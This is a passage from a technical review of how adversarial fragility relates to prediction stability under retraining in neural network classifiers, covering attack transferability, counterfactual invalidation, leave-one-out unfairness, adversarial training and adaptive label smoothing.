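The second is longer because a consistent attack can only exploit the model's error, $\hat w_\perp$. This error shrinks with more training data, and Vilucchio and colleagues found that errors under consistent attack fell faster than errors under ordinary attack. In their setting, even the best possible training method leaves some error when data are limited, so consistent attacks remain possible.

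They do not study retraining, but its effect can be calculated in their model. Suppose inputs have $d = 10{,}000$ independent Gaussian features and a typical length of 1, and the cosine of the angle between the trained model's weights and the true weights is 0.95. Training on a fresh sample keeps the weights' component in the true direction and replaces $\hat w_\perp$ with a component of similar length in a new random direction. For an input one standard deviation from the true boundary, the mean score gap is 3.04 times the noise between runs, so only 0.12% of runs put it on the other side. Yet an attacker can typically change its class with a perturbation of about 1% of the input's length, or about 3% if the attack must be consistent.

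With a million features and the same cosine, the attacker would need only a tenth of those lengths, but the flip rate would still be 0.12%. Adding dimensions therefore makes the input more fragile without making it less stable. Stability depends on the score gap in units of retraining noise, which equals the consistent margin times $\sqrt d$. More data can therefore make a network more stable even if ordinary attacks remain nearly as easy. This calculation covers only linear models retrained on new samples.

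Vilucchio and colleagues also show that the effect of adding parameters depends on whether the error under attack includes inputs that the model already misclassified. Over the range they plotted, adding parameters lowered the error under consistent attack when they counted these inputs. When they counted only predictions that the attack changed from right to wrong, the error stayed level or rose slightly. Both trends reverse with extremely many parameters.

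### Handwritten 1s and memorised shirts

The digit 1 in MNIST is the clearest natural example of inputs that are fragile but stable. Carlini and colleagues ranked the test images by attack distance and by the average confidence of a collection of networks. The 1s formed a cluster with extremely high confidence and small attack distances. A large gap between class scores that closes over a short distance implies that the scores change steeply with the input, which makes an image easier to attack but no less stable under retraining.

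Carlini and colleagues do not report how often the predicted class of a 1 changes between runs, and average confidence can be high even when two runs predict different classes. But Summers and Dinneen's MNIST networks disagreed on only 56 of the 10,000 test images (0.56%). The test set contains 1,135 ones, so even if all 56 disagreements had been on 1s, two runs would still have agreed on about 95% of the 1s.

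Other fragile images are stable under one kind of retraining but not another. Carlini and colleagues looked for training images on which separately trained networks agreed with high confidence, but which ranked in the lower half on attack distance and holdout retraining combined. The images also had to be hard to learn with privacy-preserving training, which prevents memorisation of individual examples. Among the Fashion-MNIST shirts, they found one that looks like a dress and several that look like shorts, T-shirts or pullovers. As with other memorised examples, networks predict the given labels for these images whatever the seed, but may stop doing so when training continues without them.

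### Attacks that transfer between networks

An adversarial perturbation transfers if it was computed on one network and also fools another. According to *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021), this requires the original and perturbed inputs to lie on different sides of a decision boundary in the second network as well. If a short perturbation transfers to many independently trained networks, they all have a boundary close to the original input. The input is then fragile in every run, but it is also stable if all the networks assign it the same class.

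Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, measured how far such boundaries move. They shifted each MNIST test image in the direction of an attack on one network and recorded the distance at which that network and a second one changed their answers. On average, the first network's boundary was 1.64 from the image, and the two boundaries were only 0.32 apart. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) plotted the boundaries of different models on a plane through a single image and also found that they aligned closely.

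Tramèr and colleagues' figures give a rough estimate of how far the boundary moves between runs. If its position follows a bell curve with standard deviation $t$, two runs differ by $1.13t$ on average, so $t$ is about 0.28. A typical image, at a distance of 1.64, is then nearly six standard deviations from the boundary and should almost never flip. The estimate combines averages over the whole test set, so it is a poor guide to the images closest to the boundary, which flip most. The true distance may also be less than 1.64, because their attack took a single gradient step, which may miss the shortest route.

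A perturbation can fail to transfer even when the second network has a boundary nearby. The strongest attacks for measuring input margin stop just past the attacked network's boundary. If another run's boundary is equally likely to be a little closer or a little farther away, such a perturbation will transfer only about half the time. With $t = 0.28$, going another 0.8 past the boundary raises the expected transfer rate to 98%. Transfer rates therefore depend on how far past the boundary an attack goes, as well as on how much the networks have in common.

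Models can also share vulnerabilities in many directions. Tramèr and colleagues found an average of 44 perpendicular directions in which perturbations of length up to 5 fooled one MNIST network. About 25 of these also fooled a second, deeper network. Random combinations of the shared directions fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89%, so the adversarial examples were not isolated points. Two convolutional networks of different designs shared only about two such directions, and simple attacks transferred between them 68% of the time. The researchers also built a version of MNIST on which attacks did not transfer between linear and quadratic models, so two models can both be vulnerable, but to different attacks.

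### Attacks on the blind spots of one run

Crawford and colleagues separated attacks that exploit patterns in the data from those that exploit a peculiarity of one trained network, which they call adversarial bugs. They attacked one CIFAR-10 network, then ran the original and perturbed images through four others trained the same way from different seeds. They measured how much the perturbation changed the average prediction of those four networks, and divided this change by the typical difference in that average between ordinary images of the two classes. A score of 1 means the other networks treat the perturbed image like a real image of the new class, while a score near 0 means the perturbation barely changes their predictions.

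The table covers only successful attacks, except for the accuracy column.

| Largest change to a colour value | Accuracy under attack | Attacks scoring below 0.01 | Attacks scoring below 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 23.1% | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 14.3% | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 0.3% | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

The smallest attacks were the most specific to one run. Images whose prediction an attack can change at 1/255 rank as the most fragile by attack distance, but for many of them the short distance may reflect a weakness of the attacked network that other runs do not share. If the other networks had the same boundary slightly farther away, they should have become less certain as the image approached it, so a shared boundary would not easily explain scores below 0.01.

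Two further experiments support the distinction. Crawford and colleagues applied the flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes used in training to attacked images. Ordinary attacked images kept the attacker's class 95.1% of the time, while images made not to transfer returned to their original class 85.7% of the time. The researchers also trained new networks on attacked images labelled with the attacker's randomly chosen class. Networks trained on ordinary attacked images classified 62.0% of unattacked test images correctly, so the perturbations contained information about the classes. With perturbations made not to transfer, accuracy was 11.3%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. Crawford and colleagues note that the two kinds of perturbation probably form a continuum.

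An image next to a blind spot can still have a stable prediction. Each run may have a different blind spot near the image, so attacks succeed at a short distance in every run, but the prediction changes only if a blind spot covers the image itself. The image is then fragile in every run without being close to the average boundary. The 1s are fragile but stable for a different reason.

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) seems to remove blind spots while leaving shared boundaries in place. With SAM, the share of successful 1/255 attacks that scored below 0.01 fell from 23.1% to 0.5%. But the perturbation needed to exploit patterns shared with the other networks still averaged 0.38 in $L_2$ length, the same as without SAM. This fits Somepalli and colleagues' finding that SAM makes boundaries more reproducible between runs. So a training method can make a boundary more reproducible without moving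 it away from the data.

### Do points farther from the boundary survive retraining?

Inputs that are robust but unstable should be rare among ordinary test images, because networks classify nearly all of the most robust images correctly and so mostly agree on them. Such inputs are most likely to occur where training data are scarce and the decision boundary can move a long way when the network is retrained. Research on counterfactual explanations tests points that may lie in these regions.

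A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of an input that gets the outcome a person wanted. For example, a bank might tell a rejected applicant that the model would have approved the loan with a higher income. Finding the smallest such change is mathematically the same problem as finding an adversarial perturbation. The explanation is of little use if the bank retrains its model and the new one rejects the application even with the higher income.

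Black, Fredrikson and colleagues (2021), in *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models*, measured how often this happens. They generated counterfactuals with one network and trained 100 more with different seeds. The invalidation rate is the share of those 100 networks that classify a counterfactual differently from the original network. They then used Stable Neighbor Search (SNS) to look near each counterfactual for a more stable one. SNS maximises the model's average probability for the desired class along the straight line from an all-zero input to the counterfactual. In the table, "cost" is the $L_2$ distance from the original input to the counterfactual.

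| Dataset | Cost, shortest change | Invalidation rate | Cost after SNS | Invalidation rate after SNS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 4.49 | 56% | 6.23 | 6% |
| Seizure | 8.23 | 77% | 9.60 | 13% |
| Cardiotocography | 0.06 | 49% | 0.21 | 0% |
| Warfarin dosing | 0.54 | 30% | 0.90 | 0% |
| HELOC (home loans) | 0.11 | 61% | 1.71 | 0% |
| Taiwanese credit | 2.65 | 72% | 4.68 | 4% |

Removing one training example and retraining from the same starting weights invalidated 27–64% of the counterfactuals chosen to change the input as little as possible. It can also change some confident predictions on ordinary inputs.

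A counterfactual that lies on the average boundary should fail in about half of the new runs, which does not explain rates of 72% or 77%, or the 94% that Black and colleagues found on Seizure with a different attack. Searching for the nearest point with the desired class tends to find places where the original network's boundary happens to extend unusually far towards the input. New runs do not reproduce these extensions, and most of them assign the point to the input's original class. These counterfactuals are much like attacks that exploit weaknesses specific to one network.

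Black and colleagues also found that cost predicted invalidation poorly. Across five methods of generating counterfactuals, cost explained 17% of the variation in invalidation rates on HELOC and at most 6% on the other datasets. On German Credit, a version of SNS had an average cost of 3.40 and an invalidation rate of 7%, while the shortest-change method in the table had an average cost of 4.49 and an invalidation rate of 56%.

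These results show only that a counterfactual's cost is a poor substitute for its input margin. They do not show that distance from the boundary is unimportant, because Black and colleagues did not measure the input margins of their counterfactuals. Cost is the distance from the original input, whereas the input margin is the distance from the counterfactual to its nearest boundary. In a linear model, moving farther past the boundary increases both. In a neural network, a point moving away from one boundary can approach another, and Black and colleagues prove that this can happen even with a single hidden layer.

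Their closest evidence about distance itself comes from two networks they trained with different seeds on a two-dimensional artificial dataset. Two counterfactuals are equally far from the first network's boundary, but only one keeps its class in the second network. Since the distances are equal, the difference comes from how far the boundary moved near each point. This is a single illustration, and neither point is especially robust.

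### Scoring stability from the outputs around a point

Black and colleagues suggest that confidence and local smoothness are better guides to whether a counterfactual stays valid after retraining than its distance from the original input. Their theorem bounds how much retraining only the last layer can change the model's average gradient around a point. The bound is smaller where the output of the earlier layers changes slowly with the input. They acknowledge that the theorem does not directly bound the invalidation rate, the share of counterfactuals that stop being valid after retraining.

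*Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks With Probabilistic Guarantees* combines confidence and smoothness in a score. It assumes that retrained models vary around the original model, with little variation near real data and possibly much more elsewhere. To score a point $x$, one draws $k$ random points $x_i$ from a bell curve around it and computes

$$R(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(m(x_i)-\gamma\,\|x-x_i\|\big)$$

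where $m$ is the original model's probability for the desired class and $\gamma$ is an upper limit on how steeply the original and retrained models can change. If a retrained model's average output around $x$ stays close enough to the original's, its probability at $x$ is at least $R(x)-\epsilon$ with high probability, and the guarantee gets stronger as $k$ grows.

The guarantee is often too weak to be useful. The experiments used random points with a standard deviation of 0.1 per feature. With 20 features, a random point is about 0.44 from $x$ on average, so if $\gamma$ is 1, the score cannot exceed about 0.56 even when the model gives every neighbour a probability of 1. $\gamma$ is also usually unknown, so the experiments replaced $\gamma\|x-x_i\|$ with the observed difference $|m(x)-m(x_i)|$, which gives the same formula as Hamman and colleagues' later local stability score for language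 models.

The assumption that retrained models average out to the original is also doubtful for counterfactuals, because it is hard to reconcile with Black and colleagues' 94% invalidation rate. If 94% of new models give a point a probability below 0.5, the average over all of them cannot exceed 0.53, even if the other 6% give it a probability of 1. The original model is just one training run, and the counterfactual search picks a point to which that run gives an unusually high probability.

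The practical score nevertheless worked well on 50 retrained networks. On HELOC, an average of 13.5% of the shortest-change counterfactuals kept their class when the starting weights changed. Moving them until they reached a high enough score raised this to 98.5%, while their average $L_2$ distance from the original input rose from 0.11 to 0.29. A competing method, which optimises against the worst change in the model's weights, reached 86.3% at a distance of 1.91. The score also helped to choose among real records from the dataset. The nearest record with the desired prediction kept that prediction in 51.1% of cases, and requiring a high score as well raised this to 84.0%.

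These experiments do not show whether the score works because it selects points farther from the boundary or points where the boundary moves less. A higher average probability around a point usually means the point is farther from the boundary. Lower variation could also mean this, or it could mean the region is flatter, in which case score noise moves the boundary more. Measuring attack distance before and after the search would help separate the two explanations.

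Among Hamman and colleagues' fine-tuned language models, confidence was least useful for predicting instability on the Car dataset, where its rank correlation with the range of probabilities across 40 models was 0.01. A method that randomly switches off parts of one model, without changing the input, had a correlation of 0.52. Some confident predictions must therefore have varied a lot. The experiment did not measure attack distance, so it is unknown whether any of those inputs were hard to attack.

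### The four combinations

The table gives the best documented example of each combination except the robust but unstable one, because no study here measured both a large attack distance and frequent changes of class for the same input.

| | Stable under retraining | Unstable under retraining |
|---|---|---|
| **Fragile** | Handwritten 1s in MNIST, with small attack distances but very high average confidence across networks (Carlini and colleagues) | Shortest-change counterfactuals, which lie just past one network's boundary and changed class in 30–77% of runs with new seeds (Black and colleagues) |
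| **Robust** | The most robust tenth of CIFAR-10 test images, with large attack distances and low prediction variance (Qin and colleagues) | No documented example. The nearest is a pair of artificial points equally far from the boundary, only one of which kept its class under a new seed (Black and colleagues) |

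## Whether adversarially robust training steadies predictions

In the most direct test, which Black and Fredrikson (2021) report in *Leave-one-out Unfairness*, networks trained to resist attacks generally changed their predictions between runs more often than ordinary networks did. If predictions change because the inputs lie close to a decision boundary, this training should have made them steadier, since it aims to keep boundaries farther from the data.

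The standard way to widen margins is adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked inputs instead of the originals. It looks for weights $\theta$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon}\;\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

where $\ell$ is the training error on one example and $\epsilon$, the attack radius, limits the size of the perturbation. At each update, an attack searches for the perturbation that raises the error most, and the network then learns to classify the attacked input correctly. The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several small steps and moves back inside the radius whenever it leaves it. A variant called TRADES trains on the original inputs and adds a penalty when a perturbation changes the prediction.

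Randomised smoothing has a network classify many copies of an input, each with random Gaussian noise added, and predicts the most common class. A small perturbation changes few of these classifications, so it rarely changes the prediction.

### One person's effect on other people's predictions

Black and Fredrikson were interested in fairness. They argue that a decision about someone's loan is arbitrary if it depends on whether an unrelated stranger happened to be in the training data. They define the leave-one-out unfairness of an input $x$ as

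$$\text{LUF}(x)=\max_{i,k}\;\Big|\Pr[h_S(x)=k]-\Pr[h_{S\setminus i}(x)=k]\Big|$$

Here $h_S$ is a model trained on the dataset $S$, $h_{S\setminus i}$ is one trained without example $i$, and $k$ is a class. The maximum makes this a worst case over every example that could be left out.

They used five datasets: German Credit (creditworthiness), Adult (whether a person earns more than $50,000), Seizure (brain recordings), Fashion-MNIST, and Labeled Faces in the Wild (whether two photographs show the same person). Retraining without each example in turn would have taken too much computation, so they did this for only 100 examples (50 for faces). They kept the starting weights the same and switched off the random variation in the hardware arithmetic. An input counted as affected if at least one removal changed its predicted class.

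According to the paper's introduction, up to 7% of the data were affected, but the results section gives about 7% for German Credit, 10% for Adult and 77% for pairs of faces. Every removal changed the prediction for at least one other input. Linear models were much more stable on every dataset except faces, a task they could hardly learn.

Many of the affected predictions were confident. One network was 0.87 confident that a 51-year-old self-employed woman with a bachelor's degree earned more than $50,000. When Black and Fredrikson removed a 39-year-old male service worker who had left school after 11th grade from the training data and retrained, that prediction reversed, along with about 600 others (2% of the dataset). In an initial experiment with faces, 12% of predictions changed between training sets that differed in one image, while accuracy changed by less than 2%. One pair of different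 people went from a match with a score of 0.84 to a non-match with a score of 0.07.

The face results need some caution because the training program drew new random pairs of photographs in each run, so the runs differed in more than the missing person. Black and Fredrikson repeated the experiment with fixed pairs and 25 removals and still found about 69% of predictions affected, but the network's accuracy was only 76%, compared with 87% before.

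The experiment also measures something slightly different from what the definition describes. Suppose a network approves a loan in 70% of runs, no matter who is removed from the training data. The unfairness is then zero by definition, because no removal changes the probability. But with the seed fixed, removing anyone slightly changes the course of training, much as changing one weight by the smallest possible amount did in Summers and Dinneen's experiments. Some of the 100 runs will almost certainly reverse the decision, so the applicant will count as affected. This would explain why the woman and the service worker have so little in common. It also fits Black and Fredrikson's finding that changing the seed 100 times affected more inputs than the removals did on Fashion-MNIST and German Credit, but fewer on Adult and Seizure.

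This is an advantage for studying stability, since the experiment captures ordinary variation between runs. But its percentages are much higher than churn would be, because they count every input that changes class at least once in 100 runs. An input that changes class in only 1% of runs has a 63% chance of being counted. By the flip formula, the count includes roughly every input within two and a half boundary displacements of the boundary.

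### Adversarial training and smoothing compared

Black and Fredrikson repeated the experiment with PGD, TRADES and smoothing on every dataset except faces. The table gives approximate results for adversarial training, along with test accuracy and batch size, the number of examples the network processes before each update.

| Dataset | Affected, standard training | Adversarial training | Accuracy: standard, PGD, TRADES | Batch size: standard, adversarial |
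|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 7% | Nearly three times as many | 75.0%, 74.0%, 74.5% | 32, 4 |
| Adult | 10% | About 25% with PGD | 84.2%, 82.3%, 83.2% | 128, 32 |
| Seizure | 4% | More with TRADES, no increase with PGD | 97.4%, 97.7%, 96.7% | 128, 128 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 6–8% | About twice as many | 91.1%, 78.8%, 90.2% | 128, 32 |

The introduction reports an increase of up to fivefold, but the results section reports about twofold in most cases and nearly threefold at most. Smoothing changed the share of affected inputs by less than one percentage point on most datasets.

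Lower accuracy could explain the increase in churn for PGD on Fashion-MNIST. The error rate there rose from 8.9% to 21.2%, and churn tends to rise with error. Lower accuracy can't explain the other results, where accuracy hardly changed.

Batch size is a more serious problem. For three of the datasets, the adversarially trained networks used smaller batches, so their updates were more frequent and noisier. German Credit had the largest reduction in batch size and the largest increase in affected inputs. Seizure had no reduction in batch size, and PGD caused no increase in affected inputs there, but TRADES did. Batch size is therefore probably not the whole explanation, but it may account for some of the effect attributed to adversarial training.

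The attack radii were also large. Black and Fredrikson set the radius to the smallest distance they found between two examples of different classes or, where that was zero, to a distance smaller than 99% of such distances. For a network to resist attacks of radius $\epsilon$ on two examples of different classes, the examples must be at least $2\epsilon$ apart. The closest pairs are nearer than that at these radii, so no network can meet the training objective on every example. The examples left without robustness may differ from run to run, so a smaller radius might have given a different result.

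### How wider margins can come with more flips

In the flip formula, stability depends on $d/t$, the input margin divided by the boundary displacement. Adversarial training is designed to increase $d$. It can do this by making the scores change less steeply with the input, but that increases $t$ by the same factor, so $d/t$ stays the same.

| Training | Mean score gap | Score noise | Slope | Margin $d$ | Displacement $t$ | Runs on the other side |
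|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5 | 2 | 25 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.6% |
| Shallower slope | 5 | 2 | 5 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6% |
| Shallower slope and smaller gap | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 6.7% |

In the second row, the input is five times as hard to attack as in the first, but no more stable. In the third row, the network's confidence in its answer is also lower, and the prediction flips about eleven times as often as with standard training, even though the margin is still three times as wide. These numbers are invented, and Black and Fredrikson did not measure margins or displacements. But if adversarial training did widen their networks' margins, the displacement must have grown by a larger factor than the margins for many inputs near the boundary.

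The same geometry may explain why smoothing made so little difference. If the boundary near an input is flat, most noisy copies fall on the same side as the input, so the vote matches the original network's prediction. Smoothing then leaves the boundary where it was, and retraining moves it just as far as it would have without smoothing. Smoothing can remove bumps and patches narrower than the noise, so it would help if those caused most of the flips. Its weak effect suggests that the flips in these networks came mainly from larger shifts of the boundary.

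### Why the boundary might move more

Black and Fredrikson suggest that adversarial training makes the decision boundary more sensitive to individual training examples. Standard training fits the model to each example at a single point, whereas adversarial training fits it everywhere within the attack radius of that point, so adding or removing an example can affect a larger region.

Adversarial training can increase the variance of predictions without making the decision boundary jagged. A popular picture of this effect shows a boundary winding between boxes drawn around the training examples. *Understanding Generalization in Adversarial Training via the Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) tested this picture with 20 examples in two dimensions. As the boxes grew, the boundary became more jagged and differed more between training samples, so the variance kept rising.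 In 20 dimensions, the variance rose and then fell. It did the same in logistic regression, whose boundary is always flat.

Image classifiers followed the same pattern. Yu and colleagues trained networks on separate parts of the training data and measured how much their predicted probabilities for unattacked test images varied. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the variance rose with the attack radius up to a peak and then declined. The peak came near the largest radius at which the network could still classify nearly all its attacked training images correctly. Under standard training, the variance shows a similar peak as network width increases, at the width where the network has barely enough capacity to fit its data. Somepalli and colleagues found that decision boundaries were also least reproducible at that width.

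Adversarial training may therefore steady predictions at some radii and not at others. Black and Fredrikson may have trained their networks near the peak, but they do not report how well the networks fitted the attacked training examples. On deliberately corrupted CIFAR-10 images, adversarial training with a small radius gave lower variance than standard training.

The decline at large radii is not clear evidence that the predicted classes became more stable, though. Training against strong attacks makes a network less confident, and shrinking every score reduces the variance of the probabilities without changing any predicted class. Average error also kept rising with the radius, mainly because the networks increasingly made the same mistakes in every run.

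A second possible reason lies in the attacks used during training, which depend on the network's current weights. Two nearly identical networks can get quite different perturbations of the same image, which then push their weights in different directions. Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, work out how much this can matter when two training sets differ in one example. If the training error is a convex (bowl-shaped) function of the weights, then after $T$ updates with step size $\alpha$ on $n$ examples, the expected distance between the two sets of weights is at most

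$$\alpha T\left(\frac{2L}{n}+\eta\right)$$

where $L$ limits how fast the error changes with the weights and $\eta$ is proportional to the attack radius. Standard training has only the first term, which becomes small when there are many examples. The second term does not shrink with more data, because every example in the dataset can push the two networks apart, not just the one that differs. Xiao and colleagues also prove that some extra term of this kind is unavoidable for certain training problems. In their analysis, stopping early or averaging the weights over the course of training reduces the bound. *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a modified training algorithm that restores stability in this sense.

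These results limit differences in weights and training error, but two networks with very different weights can still make the same predictions. Yu and colleagues' experiments are also evidence that this mechanism is not the main cause. When they replaced the attacks with random noise, which does not depend on the network's weights, and drew new noise at every update, the variance rose and fell in the same way. When they added the noise only once, before training, the variance kept rising.

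Memorisation is another possible explanation. Black and Fredrikson point to earlier findings that adversarially trained networks are more vulnerable to membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a particular record was in the training data. Such attacks exploit memorised examples, and a network that relies on memorised examples should change more when one is removed from its training data. Their results on the Adult dataset don't fit this explanation well. Memorisation usually makes a network more accurate on its training data than on new data, but the PGD network was about equally accurate on both, and 25% of its predictions were still affected. With TRADES, training accuracy was 8 points higher than test accuracy, so memorisation may have contributed more.

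### Comparing inputs and comparing training methods

Black and Fredrikson's result is compatible with the correlation that Qin and colleagues found, in which images with small attack distances had the highest prediction variance. Qin and colleagues compared images under one training method, whereas Black and Fredrikson compared training methods.

Suppose that with standard training the displacement is 0.08, and two inputs have margins of 0.1 and 0.2. They land on the other side of the decision boundary in 10.6% and 0.6% of runs. Adversarial training triples the margins to 0.3 and 0.6 but raises the displacement to 0.4, so the rates rise to 22.7% and 6.7%. The more fragile input is less stable under either method, but both inputs are less stable under adversarial training, even though it widens their margins. A correlation between fragility and instability within one model is therefore a reason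 to look for unstable predictions among its fragile inputs, but it does not show that making those inputs harder to attack will stabilise their predictions.

Margins can also change a great deal between runs while predictions stay almost the same. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten MNIST networks that differed only in their seeds. For each network, they recorded the share of 100 test images for which a program could prove that changing the pixels by up to 0.007 each would not alter the prediction. This share averaged 54.3% across the networks, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points, while the standard deviation of test accuracy was 0.057 points. All the networks were at least 99.4% accurate, so any two must have agreed on at least 98.8% of the test images.

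A network that did well on the first 50 images also did well on the other 50, with a correlation of at least 0.97. The seed therefore seems to have affected a network's robustness across images in general, whereas Jordan found that a seed with lucky accuracy had almost no advantage on new images. Some of the variation may reflect how easy each network was to analyse, because the program stopped analysing an image after five minutes. On photographs of frost on Mars, the standard deviation was smaller, at 5 to 12 points, and the correlation between the two halves fell as low as 0.31. The experiment shows that networks can differ widely in robustness while hardly differing in their predictions, but it doesn't test whether adversarial training makes predictions less stable, because Le and Cao used ordinary training.

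Some evidence points the other way. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) found that adversarial training substantially increased the extent to which two networks ignore the same changes to an input, even when the networks had different designs. The paper compared the networks' internal layers and did not count changes in predicted class. Adversarially trained networks may therefore process images more similarly and still disagree about borderline ones, since two networks can ignore the same changes yet assign an ambiguous image to different classes.

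### Keeping robustness across model updates

Updating a model can also change which inputs are easy to attack. In *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024) define a robustness negative flip as an input on which an attack fails against the old model but succeeds against the new one. They compared seven published CIFAR-10 models, all trained to resist attacks, on 2,000 test images. Even when the new model was more robust overall, about 2–6% of images were robustness negative flips.

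In one such update, the share of images on which an attack succeeded fell from 41.55% to 40.65%, because 7.2% of images became protected while 6.3% became vulnerable. The models differed in architecture and training method as well as seed, so these figures probably overstate how many images would change status if only the seed changed.

Angioni and colleagues tried to prevent such losses by training the new model further, with an objective that has three parts. The first is ordinary adversarial training. The second keeps the new model's scores close to those it started with, and the third keeps them close to the old model's scores, but only on attacked images that the old model classified correctly. They compared this method with two others. One preserves the old model's correct answers on unattacked images, and the other combines that approach with adversarial training. The table shows the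 average change over ten updates, in percentage points, relative to simply replacing the old model.

| Method | Correct predictions lost | Protected images lost | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve correct answers | −1.58 | +11.05 | +15.14 |
| The same, with adversarial training | −1.12 | +2.16 | +4.38 |
| Robustness-congruent training | −1.00 | −0.18 | +0.29 |

The first method did the most to keep the new model from making mistakes the old one had avoided, but it also made the model much easier to attack. Robustness-congruent training avoided most of that damage. But it did not make the models more robust overall, and it lowered the share of images that lost their protection by only 0.18 percentage points, or fewer than four of the 2,000 images.

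## Adaptive label smoothing for easily attacked examples

Adversarial training treats every training example the same way. In *Improving Uncertainty Estimates through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, the first version of their paper on calibration, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020) instead leave the images unchanged and soften the labels, usually most for the images that are easiest to attack, meaning those with the smallest attack distances. The softer labels roughly halved prediction variance on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. But the paper does not report churn, and softer labels can lower variance without preventing any changes in the predicted class.

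### Label smoothing

An ordinary label gives the correct class a value of 1 and every other class a value of 0. With such labels, the training error keeps falling as the network grows more confident, so training goes on widening the gaps between class scores even for images that the network already classifies correctly. Label smoothing moves a little of the label's weight to the other classes:

$$\tilde p = (1-\epsilon)\,p + \frac{\epsilon}{Z}$$

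Here $p$ is the ordinary label, $Z$ is the number of classes, and $\epsilon$ is the amount of smoothing (for adversarial training, it was the attack radius). With ten classes and $\epsilon = 0.02$, the correct class gets 0.982 and each of the others gets 0.002. The error is lowest when the network's probabilities match these values, so any further confidence increases it.

This puts a limit on the score gaps. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, write the training error in terms of the gaps between the correct class and the others. If all the gaps are equal, the error is lowest at a gap of

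$$M = \ln\left(\frac{Z}{\epsilon} - Z + 1\right)$$

For ten classes, that is 6.2 with $\epsilon = 0.02$ and 4.5 with $\epsilon = 0.1$. In their CIFAR-10 networks, scores ranged from about −5 to 15 with ordinary labels, but only from about −0.55 to 4.5 with $\epsilon = 0.1$.

Developers usually try several values of $\epsilon$ and choose one for the whole training set. Qin and colleagues tried values from 0 to 0.1 in steps of 0.01, and 0.02 gave the best calibration on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Choosing a separate value for each of ten groups this way would require comparing $11^{10}$, or about 26 billion, combinations. Their method instead adjusts the ten values during training.

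### How AR-AdaLS sets the labels

The method's full name is Adversarial Robustness based Adaptive Label Smoothing, or AR-AdaLS. It works as follows:

1. Train an ordinary network and attack every training and validation image to find its attack distance.
2. Sort the training images by attack distance and split them into ten equal groups. Do the same, separately, for the validation images.
3. Start a new network with ordinary labels and train it for one pass through the data.
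4. In each validation group, compare the network's average confidence with its accuracy, and use the difference to adjust the labels of the training group with the same rank.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with the new labels until training ends.

If $\tilde p_{r,t}$ is the label value of the correct class in group $r$ after $t$ passes, the adjustment is

$$\tilde p_{r,t+1} = \tilde p_{r,t} - \alpha\,\big(\text{confidence}_{r,t} - \text{accuracy}_{r,t}\big)$$

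where $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. The result has to stay above $1/Z$ and cannot exceed 1. The matching amount of smoothing is $\epsilon_r = (1-\tilde p_r)\,Z/(Z-1)$, which spreads the remaining weight evenly over the other classes.

Suppose there are ten classes, $\alpha$ is 0.005, and the network has an average confidence of 0.90 but an accuracy of 0.80 on a validation group. The label value in the matching training group falls by 0.005 × 0.10, from 1 to 0.9995. One hundred such updates would lower it to 0.95, which corresponds to an $\epsilon$ of 0.056. In practice, the gap between confidence and accuracy narrows as the network learns from the softer labels, so the updates get smaller and stop once the two are equal. If the network is underconfident on a group, the label value rises again, but never above 1.

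The comparison has to use validation images because the network fits its training images almost perfectly, which hides its overconfidence. On CIFAR-10, Qin and colleagues set aside 5,000 of the 50,000 training images for validation, or 500 per group. An accuracy of 80% measured on 500 images has a standard error of 1.8 percentage points. Every update uses the same 500 images for a given group, so this error does not average out over training, and the group's confidence can settle one or two percentage points from its true accuracy.

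### Ranking the training images

Qin and colleagues rank training images by attack distance because nearly all of them have a confidence close to 100%.

They considered two ways to rank the examples. One is to repeat the attacks during training and update the ranking as the network changes. The other is to attack an ordinary network of the same design once, beforehand, and keep that ranking. Repeated attacks give a more accurate ranking but take much more computing time. Qin and colleagues found the precomputed ranking good enough and used it for their main experiments. When they tested repeated attacks on a larger CIFAR-10 network, they recomputed the distances only twice, after 65 and 130 passes.

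Even a single ranking takes a lot of computation. Their attack takes up to 500 steps for each of three values of its constant $c$, or up to 1,500 steps per image. For 50,000 images that is up to 75 million steps, each requiring a gradient computation. Training the CIFAR-10 network for 200 passes over 45,000 images takes 9 million such computations. So the ranking could take about eight times as much computation as training the network, and more than training an ensemble of five. The advantage over an ensemble comes after training, because the finished model needs no more computation per prediction than an ordinary one.

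Repeated attacks have another possible drawback, since label smoothing can make an attack fail even when the decision boundary is still within its range. Fu and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with a very large $\epsilon$ of 0.9. Its accuracy was 74.8% under a standard 20-step attack but only 0.15% under an attack that restarted from 20 varied points. If images with softened labels only appeared harder to attack, the next ranking would move them to more robust groups, and their labels would be sharpened again. The effect became pronounced only when $\epsilon$ exceeded about 0.3. A group would need an average gap of 27 points between confidence and accuracy to reach that level in 200 updates with $\alpha = 0.005$. The problem is therefore unlikely to matter for most groups, and a precomputed ranking avoids it.

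### Effect on calibration

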